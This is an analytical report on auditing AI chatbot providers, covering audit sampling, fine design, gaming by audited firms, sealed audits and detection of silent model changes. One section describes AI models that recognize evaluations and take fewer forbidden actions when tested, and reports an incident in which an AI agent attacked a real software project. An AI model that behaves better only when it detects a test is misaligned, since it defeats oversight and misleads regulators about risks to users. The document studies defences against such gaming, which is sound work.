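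*Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) sets out the formulas for a scheme that divides firms into an ordinary group and a target group. Suppose the law caps the fine at $10,000, and each year the regulator inspects 10% of ordinary firms without fining them and 50% of target firms with the full fine. A target firm that violates expects to pay $5,000 a year in fines. Complying also gives it a chance to return to the ordinary group, where it can violate without a fine until an inspection catches it. If the firm values next year's money at 90% of this year's, that chance is worth up to about $11,800, so a target firm will comply even if compliance costs it as much as $16,800 a year. Without the two groups, inspecting every firm every year would deter only firms with compliance costs below $10,000.

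However, a firm with such high costs complies only while it is in the target group, which in this example is one year in six. Friesen shows that the scheme has no advantage over ordinary random inspection if the regulator wants full compliance. She also finds that moving firms into the target group at random can achieve the same partial compliance with fewer inspections, but only when compliance costs and the desired compliance rate are fairly low.

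*Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) shows that Harrington's result may not hold when firms differ and the regulator doesn't know their costs. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) found in a laboratory test that compliance changed less sharply than Harrington's model predicts. *Regulatory dealing* suggests another explanation for the high compliance, which is that the US Environmental Protection Agency may overlook some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere.

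For chatbots, the regulator could adapt the scheme by varying the sample size while still fining every provider it finds in breach. After a finding, it could read 4,100 conversations a month instead of 1,200, at the provider's expense, until three months passed without another finding. A provider exactly at the 1% tolerance would get through the first three months without another finding about 86% of the time. A provider at 1.5% would do so about 0.1% of the time, compared with 18% if the samples had stayed at 1,200.

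### Experiments with random audits and inspections

The strongest evidence that audits change behaviour comes from authorities that chose at random whom to audit or warn. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied more than 40,000 Danish income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and left the others unaudited. The next year, it sent randomly chosen people in both halves letters threatening an audit.

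In a study of Danish taxpayers, Kleven and colleagues put the evasion rate at 0.3% for income that employers, banks and others reported to the tax authority, and at 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Audits and letters warning of audits both led people to declare more self-reported income the following year, but had no effect on income that others had already reported. According to NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, announcing a high chance of an audit brought in substantial extra revenue. The gap between the two evasion rates suggests that independent access to an AI provider's logs could matter more than the threat of a fine, though taxpayers and AI companies differ in many ways.

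An American experiment shows that a threat can also backfire. In 1995 Minnesota tested several ways to improve compliance on about 47,000 taxpayers (Coleman 1996, *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment*). It told 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers that it would closely examine the returns they were about to file. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, in *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, found that low- and middle-income taxpayers in this group raised their payments relative to a control group. The effect was much stronger among people with more opportunity to evade.

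Among people with high incomes, however, reported income fell sharply relative to the control group. In *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (1998), Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod suggest that these taxpayers saw an audit as a negotiation. Someone who expects to bargain has a reason to start with a low figure. A large AI provider with a legal department is probably more like these taxpayers than like other taxpayers. This is a reason to fix the penalty formula in advance, so that there is little to negotiate.

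Workplace inspections are closer to the regulation of companies. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California's safety agency had randomly chosen to inspect with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. All 818 workplaces faced the threat of inspection, so these figures measure the effect of an actual visit and exclude any effect of the threat itself.

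### Auditing every provider every month

A tax authority can audit only a few of the millions of returns it receives, so most evaders escape because nobody checks them. An AI regulator has far fewer companies to watch. If there were 20 large health chatbots and reviewers spent ten minutes on each conversation, reading 1,200 conversations from every chatbot each month would take 4,000 hours, the work of about 25 full-time reviewers.

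The chance of a fine is the chance of an audit times the power of the sample. When the regulator audits everyone, deterrence therefore depends on power. With a sample of 1,200 and the threshold of 19 violations set earlier, the regulator would find a breach about 87% of the time if the chatbot's true violation rate were 2%. If it audited only one randomly chosen month a year, the chance of a fine for any given month would fall to about 7%, and the fine would have to be 12 times as large to deter equally well.

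Frequent audits also make it unlikely that a moderate violator will avoid a finding for long. At a true violation rate of 1.5%, the chance of a finding in any one month is only 44%, but the chance of going a full year without one is about 1 in 1,000.

The same repetition also exposes compliant providers to false findings. At a true rate of exactly 1%, the chance of a false finding is 3.7% in a month and about 36% over a year. The regulator could make wrongful fines less likely by giving a warning for the first finding in any 12 months and a fine for the second. A provider at exactly 1% would then have about a 7% chance of a fine in a year, while one at 1.5% would still have a 99% chance. But the violator would keep its gains from the months before its second finding, so the fine would have to be larger to offset them.

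### The fine that removes the gain

Suppose the provider saves $500,000 a month for each percentage point by which it lets the violation rate rise, and the regulator fines it after every monthly finding. The provider has an 87% chance of a fine at a rate of 2% and a 3.7% chance at exactly 1%, so moving from 1% to 2% raises the chance by about 83 percentage points. To make that move unprofitable, the fine has to exceed $500,000 / 0.83, or about $600,000. Dividing by 0.87 instead gives about $575,000, which is too low because it ignores the chance of a fine at 1%.

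The required fine is different for other violation rates:

| True violation rate | Monthly saving compared with 1% | Chance of a finding | Fine that removes the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | $50,000 | 8% | $1.2 million |
| 1.25% | $125,000 | 18% | $880,000 |
| 1.5% | $250,000 | 44% | $620,000 |
| 2% | $500,000 | 87% | $600,000 |
| 3% | $1 million | About 100% | $1.04 million |
| 5% | $2 million | About 100% | $2.08 million |

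The fine for a breach just above the limit has to be large because the audit rarely detects it. The audit will almost certainly detect a breach far above the limit, but the provider also saves more. A flat fine of $600,000 would deter a provider from running at a rate of 2%, but the same provider could run at 5% and still gain about $1.4 million a month after paying the fine.

The regulator can solve the second problem by making the fine rise with the estimated rate. Compare a flat fine of $750,000 with a fine of $750,000 for each percentage point by which the estimate exceeds 1%. In both cases, the provider pays only if the sample contains at least 19 violations. The table shows how much it gains or loses a month, on average, compared with staying at 1%:

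| True violation rate | Flat fine | Rising fine |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25% | Gains $20,000 | Gains $40,000 |
| 1.5% | Loses $50,000 | About even |
| 2% | Loses $130,000 | Loses $200,000 |
| 3% | Gains $280,000 | Loses $480,000 |
| 5% | Gains $1.28 million | Loses $980,000 |

The flat fine works slightly better near the limit and much worse further above it. Once a provider expects a finding anyway, a flat fine gives it no reason to avoid further violations. Under the rising fine, every further increase in violations costs more than it saves, but a provider that stays just over the limit still makes a small profit.

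Combining a fixed fine with a fine per percentage point works better than using either alone. A fine of $1 million plus $1 million per percentage point would remove the gain at every rate above 1%. However, a provider exactly at the limit would pay about $62,000 a month on average because of false findings. It could avoid most of these fines by keeping its rate somewhat lower.

Very large fines push providers further below the limit. With a flat fine of $5 million, the same provider would do best at a rate of about 0.85%. The lower rate might be welcome if the provider reached it by giving better advice, but it could also reach it by having the chatbot refuse more questions.

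Any fine that starts abruptly also gives the provider a strong reason to contest individual verdicts. If the sample contains exactly 19 violations, getting one overturned saves the whole $750,000 under the flat fine and about $440,000 under the rising one. Basing the rising fine on the lower confidence bound would nearly remove this jump, because with 19 violations the bound is just above 1%. But the bound is always lower than the estimate, so the charge per percentage point would have to be more than twice as high to deter a rate of 2%.

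All these figures depend on the provider's savings, which the regulator doesn't know. It could estimate them from the provider's spending on safety staff and computing, or from how much revenue the riskier answers bring in. When the fine is close to the minimum, underestimating the savings is a more serious mistake than overestimating them, because a fine that covers 90% of the gain still leaves violating profitable. A legal cap on fines can also leave violating profitable. Illinois's limits of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones would be high enough for the provider in this example at a rate of 2%, but not for one that saved $10 million a month.

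## When the audited party games the sample

A provider that faces a fine can make its chatbot safer, or it can make only the sampled conversations look safer, which may be cheaper. If the health chatbot's provider saves $500,000 a month by letting its violation rate rise to 2%, it keeps all of it as long as the auditor measures 1%. The best measurements of this kind of gaming come from pollution control, where researchers have compared official readings with independent ones.

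### Air monitors that run one day in six

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits particulate matter, the tiny airborne particles in smoke and dust, and uses fixed monitoring sites to judge whether each county complies. Running a site every day costs roughly $41,000 a year, compared with $21,000 for one day in six, so many sites use the cheaper schedule. A random schedule would cost more to administer. Instead, the EPA publishes a public calendar of the next year's monitoring days.

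In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around 1,193 of these sites on monitored days and on the other five. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. There was no gap around sites with daily monitoring. At 490 sites that closed, the gap disappeared afterward because pollution rose on what had been the monitoring days and barely changed on the others, so someone had apparently been holding pollution down on monitoring days.

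The gap averaged 1.6%, but it exceeded 7% after months in which a county's particulate level was above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. It was close to zero when the air had recently been clean. If a 7% gap lasted all year, a site that recorded an average of 14.5 would have a true average of about 15.3, so a county in breach would appear to comply.

Local governments probably contributed to this. When they expect bad air, many issue warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy. Zou found that they were 10% more likely to start such a warning on a monitoring day. Sites that monitored one day in three had no statistically significant gap, which suggests that more frequent monitoring would help even with a public calendar. A chatbot regulator has an easier remedy, which is to store every day's conversations and decide afterwards which ones to read.

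### Extra water samples that dilute bad results

Water suppliers could improve their results by taking more samples. Until 2016, a US rule limited how often tap water could test positive for coliforms, a group of bacteria that can indicate contamination. If a supplier took at least 40 samples in a month, no more than 5% could be positive, and if it took fewer, no more than one sample could be positive (J. J. Keller, 2024).

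A supplier with two positives in 39 samples was in violation. If it took one more sample and the result was negative, it had two positives in 40, or exactly 5%, and it complied. A larger supplier with three positives in 40 samples could also get down to 5% with 20 more negative samples.

Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead (2009), in *Sampling Out*, found this behaviour in monthly data from more than 500 Massachusetts water systems between 1993 and 2003. The systems most likely to avoid a violation by taking extra samples were also the most likely to take them. If every system had taken only the legally required number of samples, a significant number of additional violations would have occurred. The EPA later removed the monthly violation for multiple positive samples, and its *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* require a supplier with signs of contamination to investigate instead.

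A chatbot provider with 19 violations in 1,200 conversations could submit another 800 harmless conversations about vitamins, which would lower its measured violation rate from 1.6% to just under 1%. The regulator can prevent this by fixing the number of conversations before the month begins and ignoring any that the provider adds.

### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

In September 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The software looked for signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers in a laboratory. During a test, it ran the pollution controls fully. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

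Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions by attaching measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Testing more cars in the laboratory would only have made the wrong figure more precise. For a chatbot, the equivalent of a road test is measuring its deployment traffic.

### Auditors whom the factory pays

In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors falsified results on the polluters' behalf. A 1996 court order requires plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly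 40,000. Many auditors evidently hadn't taken all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old arrangement. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

| | Ordinary plants | Plants under the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
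| Payment | The plant paid a price it had negotiated | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Checks | Little oversight | Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the auditor's readings matched the engineers' |

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit, and a suspicious number of reported readings were just below it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

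About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less, with emissions lower by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings normally vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. More truthful measurement seems to have improved compliance without higher fines.

### AI models that recognize tests

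Volkswagen's engineers programmed their cars to behave differently in tests, but an AI model can do this without anyone programming it to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, the best model would have correctly picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues found that models took fewer forbidden covert actions when they were aware of being tested.

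More recent evidence comes from an accident during a routine security test in July 2026, when AI agents acted against real people and organizations. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, described the accident in its *Incident Report*. In October, it published an investigation of why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. When AISI replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer or better at recognizing tests, and the lower attack rate alone doesn't show which. Recognition doesn't explain everything, however, because telling Mythos 5 that its target was real did not make it attack less.

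A provider could also create the difference deliberately. If it suspected that certain accounts belonged to an auditor, it could give them a more cautious version of its chatbot. The cause matters little to the auditor, since in both cases the test answers are better than the ones users get.

deVadoss calculated how badly this can mislead an audit. He used the same audit as in his example about small groups, in which a system passes with 11 failures or fewer in 400 items and the tolerance is 5%. He assumed that the system fails 60% less often on any item it recognizes as a test. If it recognizes every test, a true failure rate of 6% appears as 2.4%, so the auditor expects about ten failures instead of 24. If it recognizes half of them, the rate appears as 4.2%. The table shows the chance that a system over the tolerance passes:

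| True failure rate | Recognizes no tests | Recognizes half | Recognizes three-quarters | Recognizes all | Sealed audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.2% | 8.7% | 33% | 74% | 0.2% |
| 8% | About 0% | 0.5% | 6% | 37% | About 0% |
| 10% | About 0% | About 0% | 0.6% | 12% | About 0% |

The 60% is an assumption, not a measurement of any real model. Under this assumption, a health chatbot with a true violation rate of 2% would have a measured rate of 0.8%. The regulator's chance of finding the 19 violations it needs in 1,200 conversations would fall from 87% to less than 1%. A larger sample would make matters worse, because it would provide stronger evidence for the false conclusion that the true rate is below 1%.

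### How a sealed audit works

The last column of the table refers to a sealed audit, which takes its sample from deployment traffic and keeps the selection secret until the chatbot has answered. For the health chatbot, it could work like this:

1. Before the month begins, the regulator secretly draws 1,200 random numbers between 1 and 10 million. It also generates a long random key.
2. It puts the list and the key through a mathematical function that turns them into a short code, and publishes the code. Nobody can work out the list from the code, and the regulator can't later find a different list that gives the same one. Cryptographers call such a code a commitment.
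3. The provider numbers the conversations in the order in which they start, and stores them.
4. After the month ends, the regulator collects the conversations whose numbers are on its list, and graders judge them.
5. The regulator publishes the list and the key with its findings. Anyone can put them through the same function and check that they produce the original code.

If the month's total is hard to predict, the regulator can draw from a longer range and ignore any numbers that no conversation reached.

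The method removes the bias because neither the chatbot nor the provider can detect during a conversation whether that conversation is in the sample. A chatbot that gives safer advice when a conversation looks like a test is no more likely to do so in a sampled conversation than in any other. On average, sampled conversations therefore contain violations at the same rate as the rest. The provider can lower the expected measured rate only by lowering the violation rate in its real traffic.

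The commitment also prevents the regulator from discarding a sample that looks good for the provider and drawing another. Medicare billers worry about such redrawing.

Sampling does not stop a provider that stores the conversations itself from deleting or rewriting the bad ones when the regulator asks for them. The regulator could require the provider to publish a cryptographic hash of each day's logs at the end of that day, so that any later change would show. The provider might still falsify the logs before it computed the hash. To detect this, the regulator could hold some conversations of its own from ordinary accounts and check that the logs reproduce them word for word. Such test conversations are a poor way to measure the violation rate, but they would work well for detecting falsified logs if the provider couldn't identify them.

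deVadoss attaches two conditions to his result. The people who judge the sample must be independent of the provider, and the system must not be able to detect their work while it is still answering. If reviewers started reading sampled conversations on the provider's own servers halfway through the month, the provider might learn which users the regulator had picked and treat them more carefully from then on. Waiting until the month is over avoids this, at the price of slower results.

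A sealed audit also needs real users, so a regulator can't use one to approve a chatbot before release. It measures only what was in service during the audit period, so a provider can change the model without notice the day after it ends.

### Declaring an easier mix of questions

Before release, an auditor has to use test questions and weight the results by the mix of contexts the provider expects. In the earlier example, the chatbot's violation rate was 1.28% when 20% of its conversations were about medicines and 0.69% when 10% were. A provider that expects 20% could declare 10% and seem to comply.

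deVadoss proposes a penalty that depends on how well the declaration matches later traffic. Each real conversation gets a score:

score = sum over all contexts of (declared share − actual)²

Here "actual" is 1 for the context the conversation belongs to and 0 for the others. If the audited party declares 10% medicines and 90% other, a conversation about medicines scores (0.1 − 1)² + (0.9 − 0)², or 1.62. Any other conversation scores (0.1 − 0)² + (0.9 − 1)², or 0.02. If a fifth of real conversations concern medicines, the average is 0.2 × 1.62 + 0.8 × 0.02, or 0.34. A truthful declaration of 20% would average 0.32, the lowest possible average.

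The regulator charges the provider its average score multiplied by a sum of money. Even a truthful provider scores 0.32 on average, since no declaration can predict every conversation. The regulator could subtract this 0.32 without changing the incentive, because it depends only on the real traffic. The provider would then pay in proportion to the 0.02 that its misstatement added.

Suppose the provider gets a certificate worth $10 million if a test of 1,200 conversations finds six violations or fewer. Falsely declaring 10% would raise its chance of passing from about 0.6% to 28%, which is worth about $2.7 million. If the regulator charged $200 million times the excess score, the misstatement would cost the provider $4 million, more than it would gain.

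A small misstatement still would. Declaring 19.5% instead of 20% would be worth about $15,000 and cost $10,000. The penalty grows with the square of the misstatement, while the benefit of a small one grows roughly in proportion, so some shading is nearly always profitable. deVadoss therefore treats the penalty as a way to limit how much a false declaration can hide. He tested it on 500 simulated deployments, each with eight kinds of use:

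| Penalty multiplier, compared with the certificate's value | Share of providers for which the truth paid best | Chance that a system over the tolerance was certified |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2% | 46% |
| Equal | 38% | 34% |
| 5 times | 82% | 1.2% |
| 10 times | 88% | 0.2% |

With a multiplier of ten, one provider in eight could still gain by misstating its mix, but systems over the tolerance were certified about as rarely as if every provider had told the truth.

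The penalty can also fall on an honest provider whose users change their habits, for instance when a newspaper article about a blood-pressure drug sends thousands of patients to the chatbot. A regulator could reduce this problem by letting providers update their declarations during the year. It could also replace declarations with sealed audits once the chatbot has enough users, because a random sample of real traffic has the right mix automatically.

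### Known schedules and shrinking samples

Companies that report on themselves have further ways to mislead an auditor. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulated a company that reports a fairness measure in each of 12 rounds, along with the number of people behind the figure. In some rounds, an auditor finds out the true value. It flags the report if the difference is larger than sampling error would normally explain:

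|reported value − true value| > 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Burnat and Davidson tried five audit policies. The first used a single audit, and the second audited every third round. The third audited four rounds chosen at random, but the company could see the schedule in advance. The fourth also audited every third round, but with a minimum sample size. The fifth began auditing every round after an audit found something suspicious.

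All five policies caught a company that overstated its result by 5 percentage points in every round, but none caught a company that read the schedule and overstated its result by the same amount only in the unaudited rounds. The policy that reacts to suspicion failed because its regular audits never found anything suspicious. This is a more extreme case of Zou's result, since the company times its overstatements to avoid every audit.

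The remedy is to keep the selected rounds secret, which Burnat and Davidson expect to help but did not simulate. If the auditor secretly picks four of the 12 rounds at random and the company cheats in eight, the company escapes detection only if the auditor picks all four honest rounds, a 1 in 495 chance. A company that cheats in only one round has a two in three chance of escaping, but gains much less.

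A company can also hide a bias by reporting on fewer people. When p is 50%, the auditor's margin is 3.1 points for a sample of 1,000 and 9.8 points for a sample of 100, so a 5-point overstatement is obvious in the larger sample but looks like ordinary sampling error in the smaller one. In the simulation, a company that cut its sample from 1,000 to 100 escaped detection even when the auditor checked it repeatedly.

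A minimum sample size of 500 fixes this. The margin at 500 is 4.4 points, so a 5-point overstatement is detectable again, and the auditor automatically flags any smaller sample. The minimum doesn't help when the company knows the schedule, and it doesn't help the people the company left out. If the company reports on 100 of 1,000 people, the other 900 may be affected just as much, but they no longer appear in any official figure.

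Burnat and Davidson suggest why regulators rarely set such a minimum. It would penalize companies that really do have few users, a company could challenge any particular number in court as arbitrary, and current EU law gives firms a lot of freedom in how they measure things. Changing the burden of proof would avoid some of these difficulties. In the simulation, a small sample helps the company because the auditor has to prove that the report is wrong. A small sample would not help a company that had to prove its own compliance. With 100 conversations and no violations, the upper confidence bound on its violation rate would be about 3%, and it would need at least 299 clean conversations to show that the rate was no higher than 1%. When the regulator has the burden of proof, as it should before a fine, it has to choose the sample size itself.

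Like deVadoss's figures, these results come from a computer model that involved no real company or AI system. Burnat and Davidson deliberately chose sample sizes at which shrinking the sample would work, and their simulated companies followed fixed scripts instead of looking for the best way to cheat. The simulation shows that these tricks can defeat certain rules, but it can't show how often companies would try them.

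In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether more than 1,300 American air monitors tended to shut down on days when local governments had forecast bad air, and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. A chatbot regulator could similarly test whether conversations go missing from a provider's logs more often after a faulty update or during a surge of medical questions. It could also count every missing conversation in the sample as a violation, much as Medicare treats a claim without records as overpaid.

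### Who should appoint, pay and check the auditors

All of these safeguards fail if the provider controls the people who judge the sample. Under the Illinois law described earlier, the developer will hire its own auditor, and the EU's largest platforms already pay for theirs. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares auditing in nine industries and warns that auditors chosen by the company they audit tend to be lenient so that it will hire them again.

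Rules about independence may not be enough to prevent this. In Gujarat, an auditor could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off any auditor who filed false reports. False reporting was still widespread, because plants could look for a lenient auditor and the regulator hardly read the reports.

Duflo and colleagues explain that the four changes in the Gujarat experiment support each other. A higher fee without rechecks would leave room for bribes. Rechecks without random assignment would still give auditors a reason to build a reputation for leniency. If the fee were too low, randomly assigned auditors couldn't afford to take the measurements. The experiment tested the changes together, so nobody knows how much each contributed, and a regulator that copied only the cheapest one couldn't count on the same result.

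Assigning auditors may also fail if the auditor and the audited party can do other business with each other. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examines Chinese cities whose pollution-monitoring stations are run by firms that the cities did not choose. Some cities gave their assigned firm other contracts, and air pollution dropped noticeably around the time they signed. Officials young enough for promotion seem to have driven this, since a reform had no effect on such contracts among officials aged 58 and older. An AI regulator should therefore forbid auditors to sell consulting or software to the providers they audit, both during the audit and for some years afterwards.

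Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, and that private auditors handle more routine work under public supervision. They suggest funding this with both public money and industry fees. Their comparison describes how industries arrange audits but doesn't measure which arrangement works best, so the Gujarat experiment is stronger evidence on how to pay auditors. Both sources are compatible with a simple scheme for chatbots, in which every provider pays a fixed fee into a common fund and the regulator assigns reviewers and pays them the same amount whatever they find.

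Someone also has to check the reviewers. Copying Gujarat's 20% recheck would mean regrading 240 of the 1,200 conversations. This would be less informative for chatbots than for factories, because every pollution reading gives a number to compare, while most conversations contain no violation for a reviewer to miss. Suppose the true violation rate is 2%, so the sample contains about 24 violations, and a lenient reviewer overlooks half of them. The recheck would have about a 93% chance of including at least one of those 12. But if a careful reviewer overlooked only two, the recheck would still have about a 36% chance of including at least one, so a single audit can't reliably distinguish the two reviewers.

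The regulator could learn more about how often a reviewer misses violations by mixing in 50 conversations that it already knows contain them. A reviewer who detects 90% of violations would catch about 45, while one who misses half would catch about 25. These conversations should come from earlier audits and look like the rest of the sample, because reviewers too can be more careful when they recognize a test.

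Sealed audits offer a similar check on companies that sell safety tests. deVadoss suggests scoring each company by comparing the failure rate it predicted with the results of the sealed sample. Consider a system with a true failure rate of 6%, which one company reports as 2.4% because the system recognized its tests, and another reports correctly. With a sealed sample of 400, the first company would score worse than the second in about 95% of audits. A regulator could publish these scores and stop accepting certificates from companies that repeatedly predict failure rates that are too low.

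## When the system or its use changes after the audit

An audit measures how often a chatbot broke the rule during one period. The health chatbot could pass in March and have twice the violation rate in April because the provider changed the model or people started asking it different questions. A change in the violation rate after an audit is called drift.

### Two causes of drift

The overall violation rate, Σ q_c p_c, can drift because the shares of different kinds of use (q_c) change or because the violation rates within them (p_c) do. If a prime marks the new values, the change in the overall rate is:

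change = Σ (q′_c − q_c) p_c + Σ q′_c (p′_c − p_c)

The left-hand sum is the effect of changed use, and the right-hand sum is the effect of a changed system.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists examples of changes in use, such as new users and new kinds of question, and of changes to the system, such as updates to the model, its documents, its tools or its refusal policy.

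Suppose 10% of the health chatbot's conversations are about medicines, and the chatbot breaks the dose rule in 6% of those and 0.1% of the rest. During flu season, the share about medicines rises to 15%, and an update raises the violation rate in those conversations to 8%.

| | Before | Only the use changes | Only the chatbot changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share about medicines | 10% | 15% | 10% | 15% |
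| Violation rate, medicines | 6% | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| Violation rate, other | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Overall violation rate | 0.69% | 0.99% | 0.89% | 1.29% |

The flu season alone raises the overall rate from 0.69% to 0.99%, although the chatbot answers every question as it did before. If medicines had reached 16% of conversations, the provider would have been in breach without changing anything. The flu season and the update together raise the rate by 0.6 percentage points, and the formula attributes half of that to each. This split depends on the order of calculation, because the update adds only 0.2 points at the old mix of questions. A regulator that bases penalties on the split should set the formula in advance.

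It is debatable whether the provider should be held responsible for changes in use. A surge of new users can reach the chatbot within days, and no provider can retrain a model that fast. But the bad advice is just as dangerous whatever brought the users, and the provider sees its own traffic before anyone else does. It can also respond without retraining, for example by having the chatbot refer dose questions to a pharmacist. Sometimes the provider has caused the change, by advertising to people with chronic illnesses.

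If a change in use that the provider didn't cause explains the whole excess, I would still hold the provider to the overall rate but give it a month to respond before any fine. Separate limits for each kind of use would avoid the dispute, but the total number of violations could then keep growing as more people asked about medicines.

### When an audit result should lapse

Under deVadoss's conformance claim, a certificate lapses at a fixed horizon, on a change of configuration or on an alarm, whichever comes first.

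A fixed expiry date on the audit certificate limits how long an unnoticed change can continue. deVadoss argues that operating past that date without a new audit should be a violation in itself, so that a court needn't decide whether the provider acted reasonably. He compares the certificate to an aircraft's airworthiness certificate, which stays in force only while the aircraft gets its required maintenance.

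A configuration change is a more direct reason for a result to lapse, because measurements of one model may not apply to its replacement. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tested this with a system that had to keep its miss rate below 10%. After a smaller model replaced the original, the miss rate rose to 15.4% with the old model's calibration but was 8.9% with fresh calibration.

Changes to other parts of a system can matter as much. Paul and Nandy studied an advisory chatbot that looked up its answers in a collection of 84,000 documents. The company rebuilt the collection weekly without reassessing the chatbot. After three rebuilds over six weeks, the rate of made-up answers had risen from 3.2% to 7.1%. Both rates come from the same 500 test questions, so a change in use can't explain the rise, and chance is unlikely to. The company also edited the chatbot's instructions three times in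 eight weeks, which may have contributed. The rates don't measure how often the chatbot made up answers to the 12,000 real queries it received each day.

Paul and Nandy argue that rebuilding a document collection doesn't clearly count as the "substantial modification" that triggers a new assessment under the EU's AI Act. Under their proposal, some changes would trigger automated tests within four hours, others would also need human review within 48 hours, and an unexpected new capability would require a full reassessment.

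*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) proposes a similar scheme. A provider would log every change to components such as instructions, filters and tools. It would update its documentation if answers to a large set of prompts drifted past a threshold, and repeat the full evaluation after a large change in capabilities or refusals. The paper's thresholds are only illustrative. The European standards body ETSI has also published a specification for continuous audits, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), but Paul and Nandy note that it sets no triggers specific to language models.

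After a small change, the regulator could let the certificate continue provisionally if the provider reports the change. The regulator would then read extra conversations over the following weeks. Cancelling the certificate after every change would be too strict, because a provider that discovers its chatbot giving dangerous advice should be able to correct the instructions that afternoon without losing its right to operate.

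Neither a fixed date nor a duty to report changes will promptly reveal a change nobody intended. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) describes two bugs that degraded some of its Claude models' answers between 5 August and 5 September 2025. Someone has to keep testing the service to catch failures like these.

### Testing whether a service still runs the same model

Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Most publish detailed safety evaluations, but none lets an outsider verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated. A model can also change while its name stays the same, as "deepseek-chat" did through ten documented releases in 19 months.

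Outsiders can test for changes statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same prompts repeatedly to a commercial service and to a reference copy of the model. If the two models are the same, the service's answers should resemble the reference answers as closely as they resemble one another. The test measures the gap in resemblance, then repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two groups to see how often chance produces a gap as large. With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77% against changes such as compressing the model to save money.

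Most companies don't publish their models, so a tester may have to compare a service's current outputs with its earlier ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tracked the probabilities that a model assigns to possible first tokens (words or parts of words) of its answer. They sent the letter "x" every hour and looked for shifts much larger than the service's usual fluctuations. The method can detect a single step of further training and costs about 14 cents a year per service. However, only 23% of the services they could reach on a large marketplace disclosed these probabilities.

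Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid that limitation by looking for prompts where two first tokens are almost equally likely. A tiny change to the model can then alter which token is more likely, and this shows up in the text of the answers.

| Test | Services tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31, in summer 2024 | 11 differed from the published model |
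| Chauvin and colleagues (2025) | 189, hourly over more than four months | 37 suspected changes |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2026) | 53, daily for 23 days | 8 lasting changes |

Few of these changes have a confirmed cause. One of the eight matched a public notice that the host Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

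A detected change doesn't mean that violations have become more common, since the tests also detect harmless changes in software or hardware. But the 37 suspected changes amount to less than one per service per year, which is few enough for a regulator to take a new sample after each.

The tests can also miss changes that matter. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three product changes in March and April 2026 made Anthropic's coding tool worse, while the underlying model stayed the same. A test of the model alone would have missed all three. Changes that affect only some requests are hard to detect too. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the test from Gao and colleagues did no better than chance when another model supplied 20% of the answers. One of Anthropic's 2025 bugs affected a smaller share than that, 16% of requests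 to one model at its peak.

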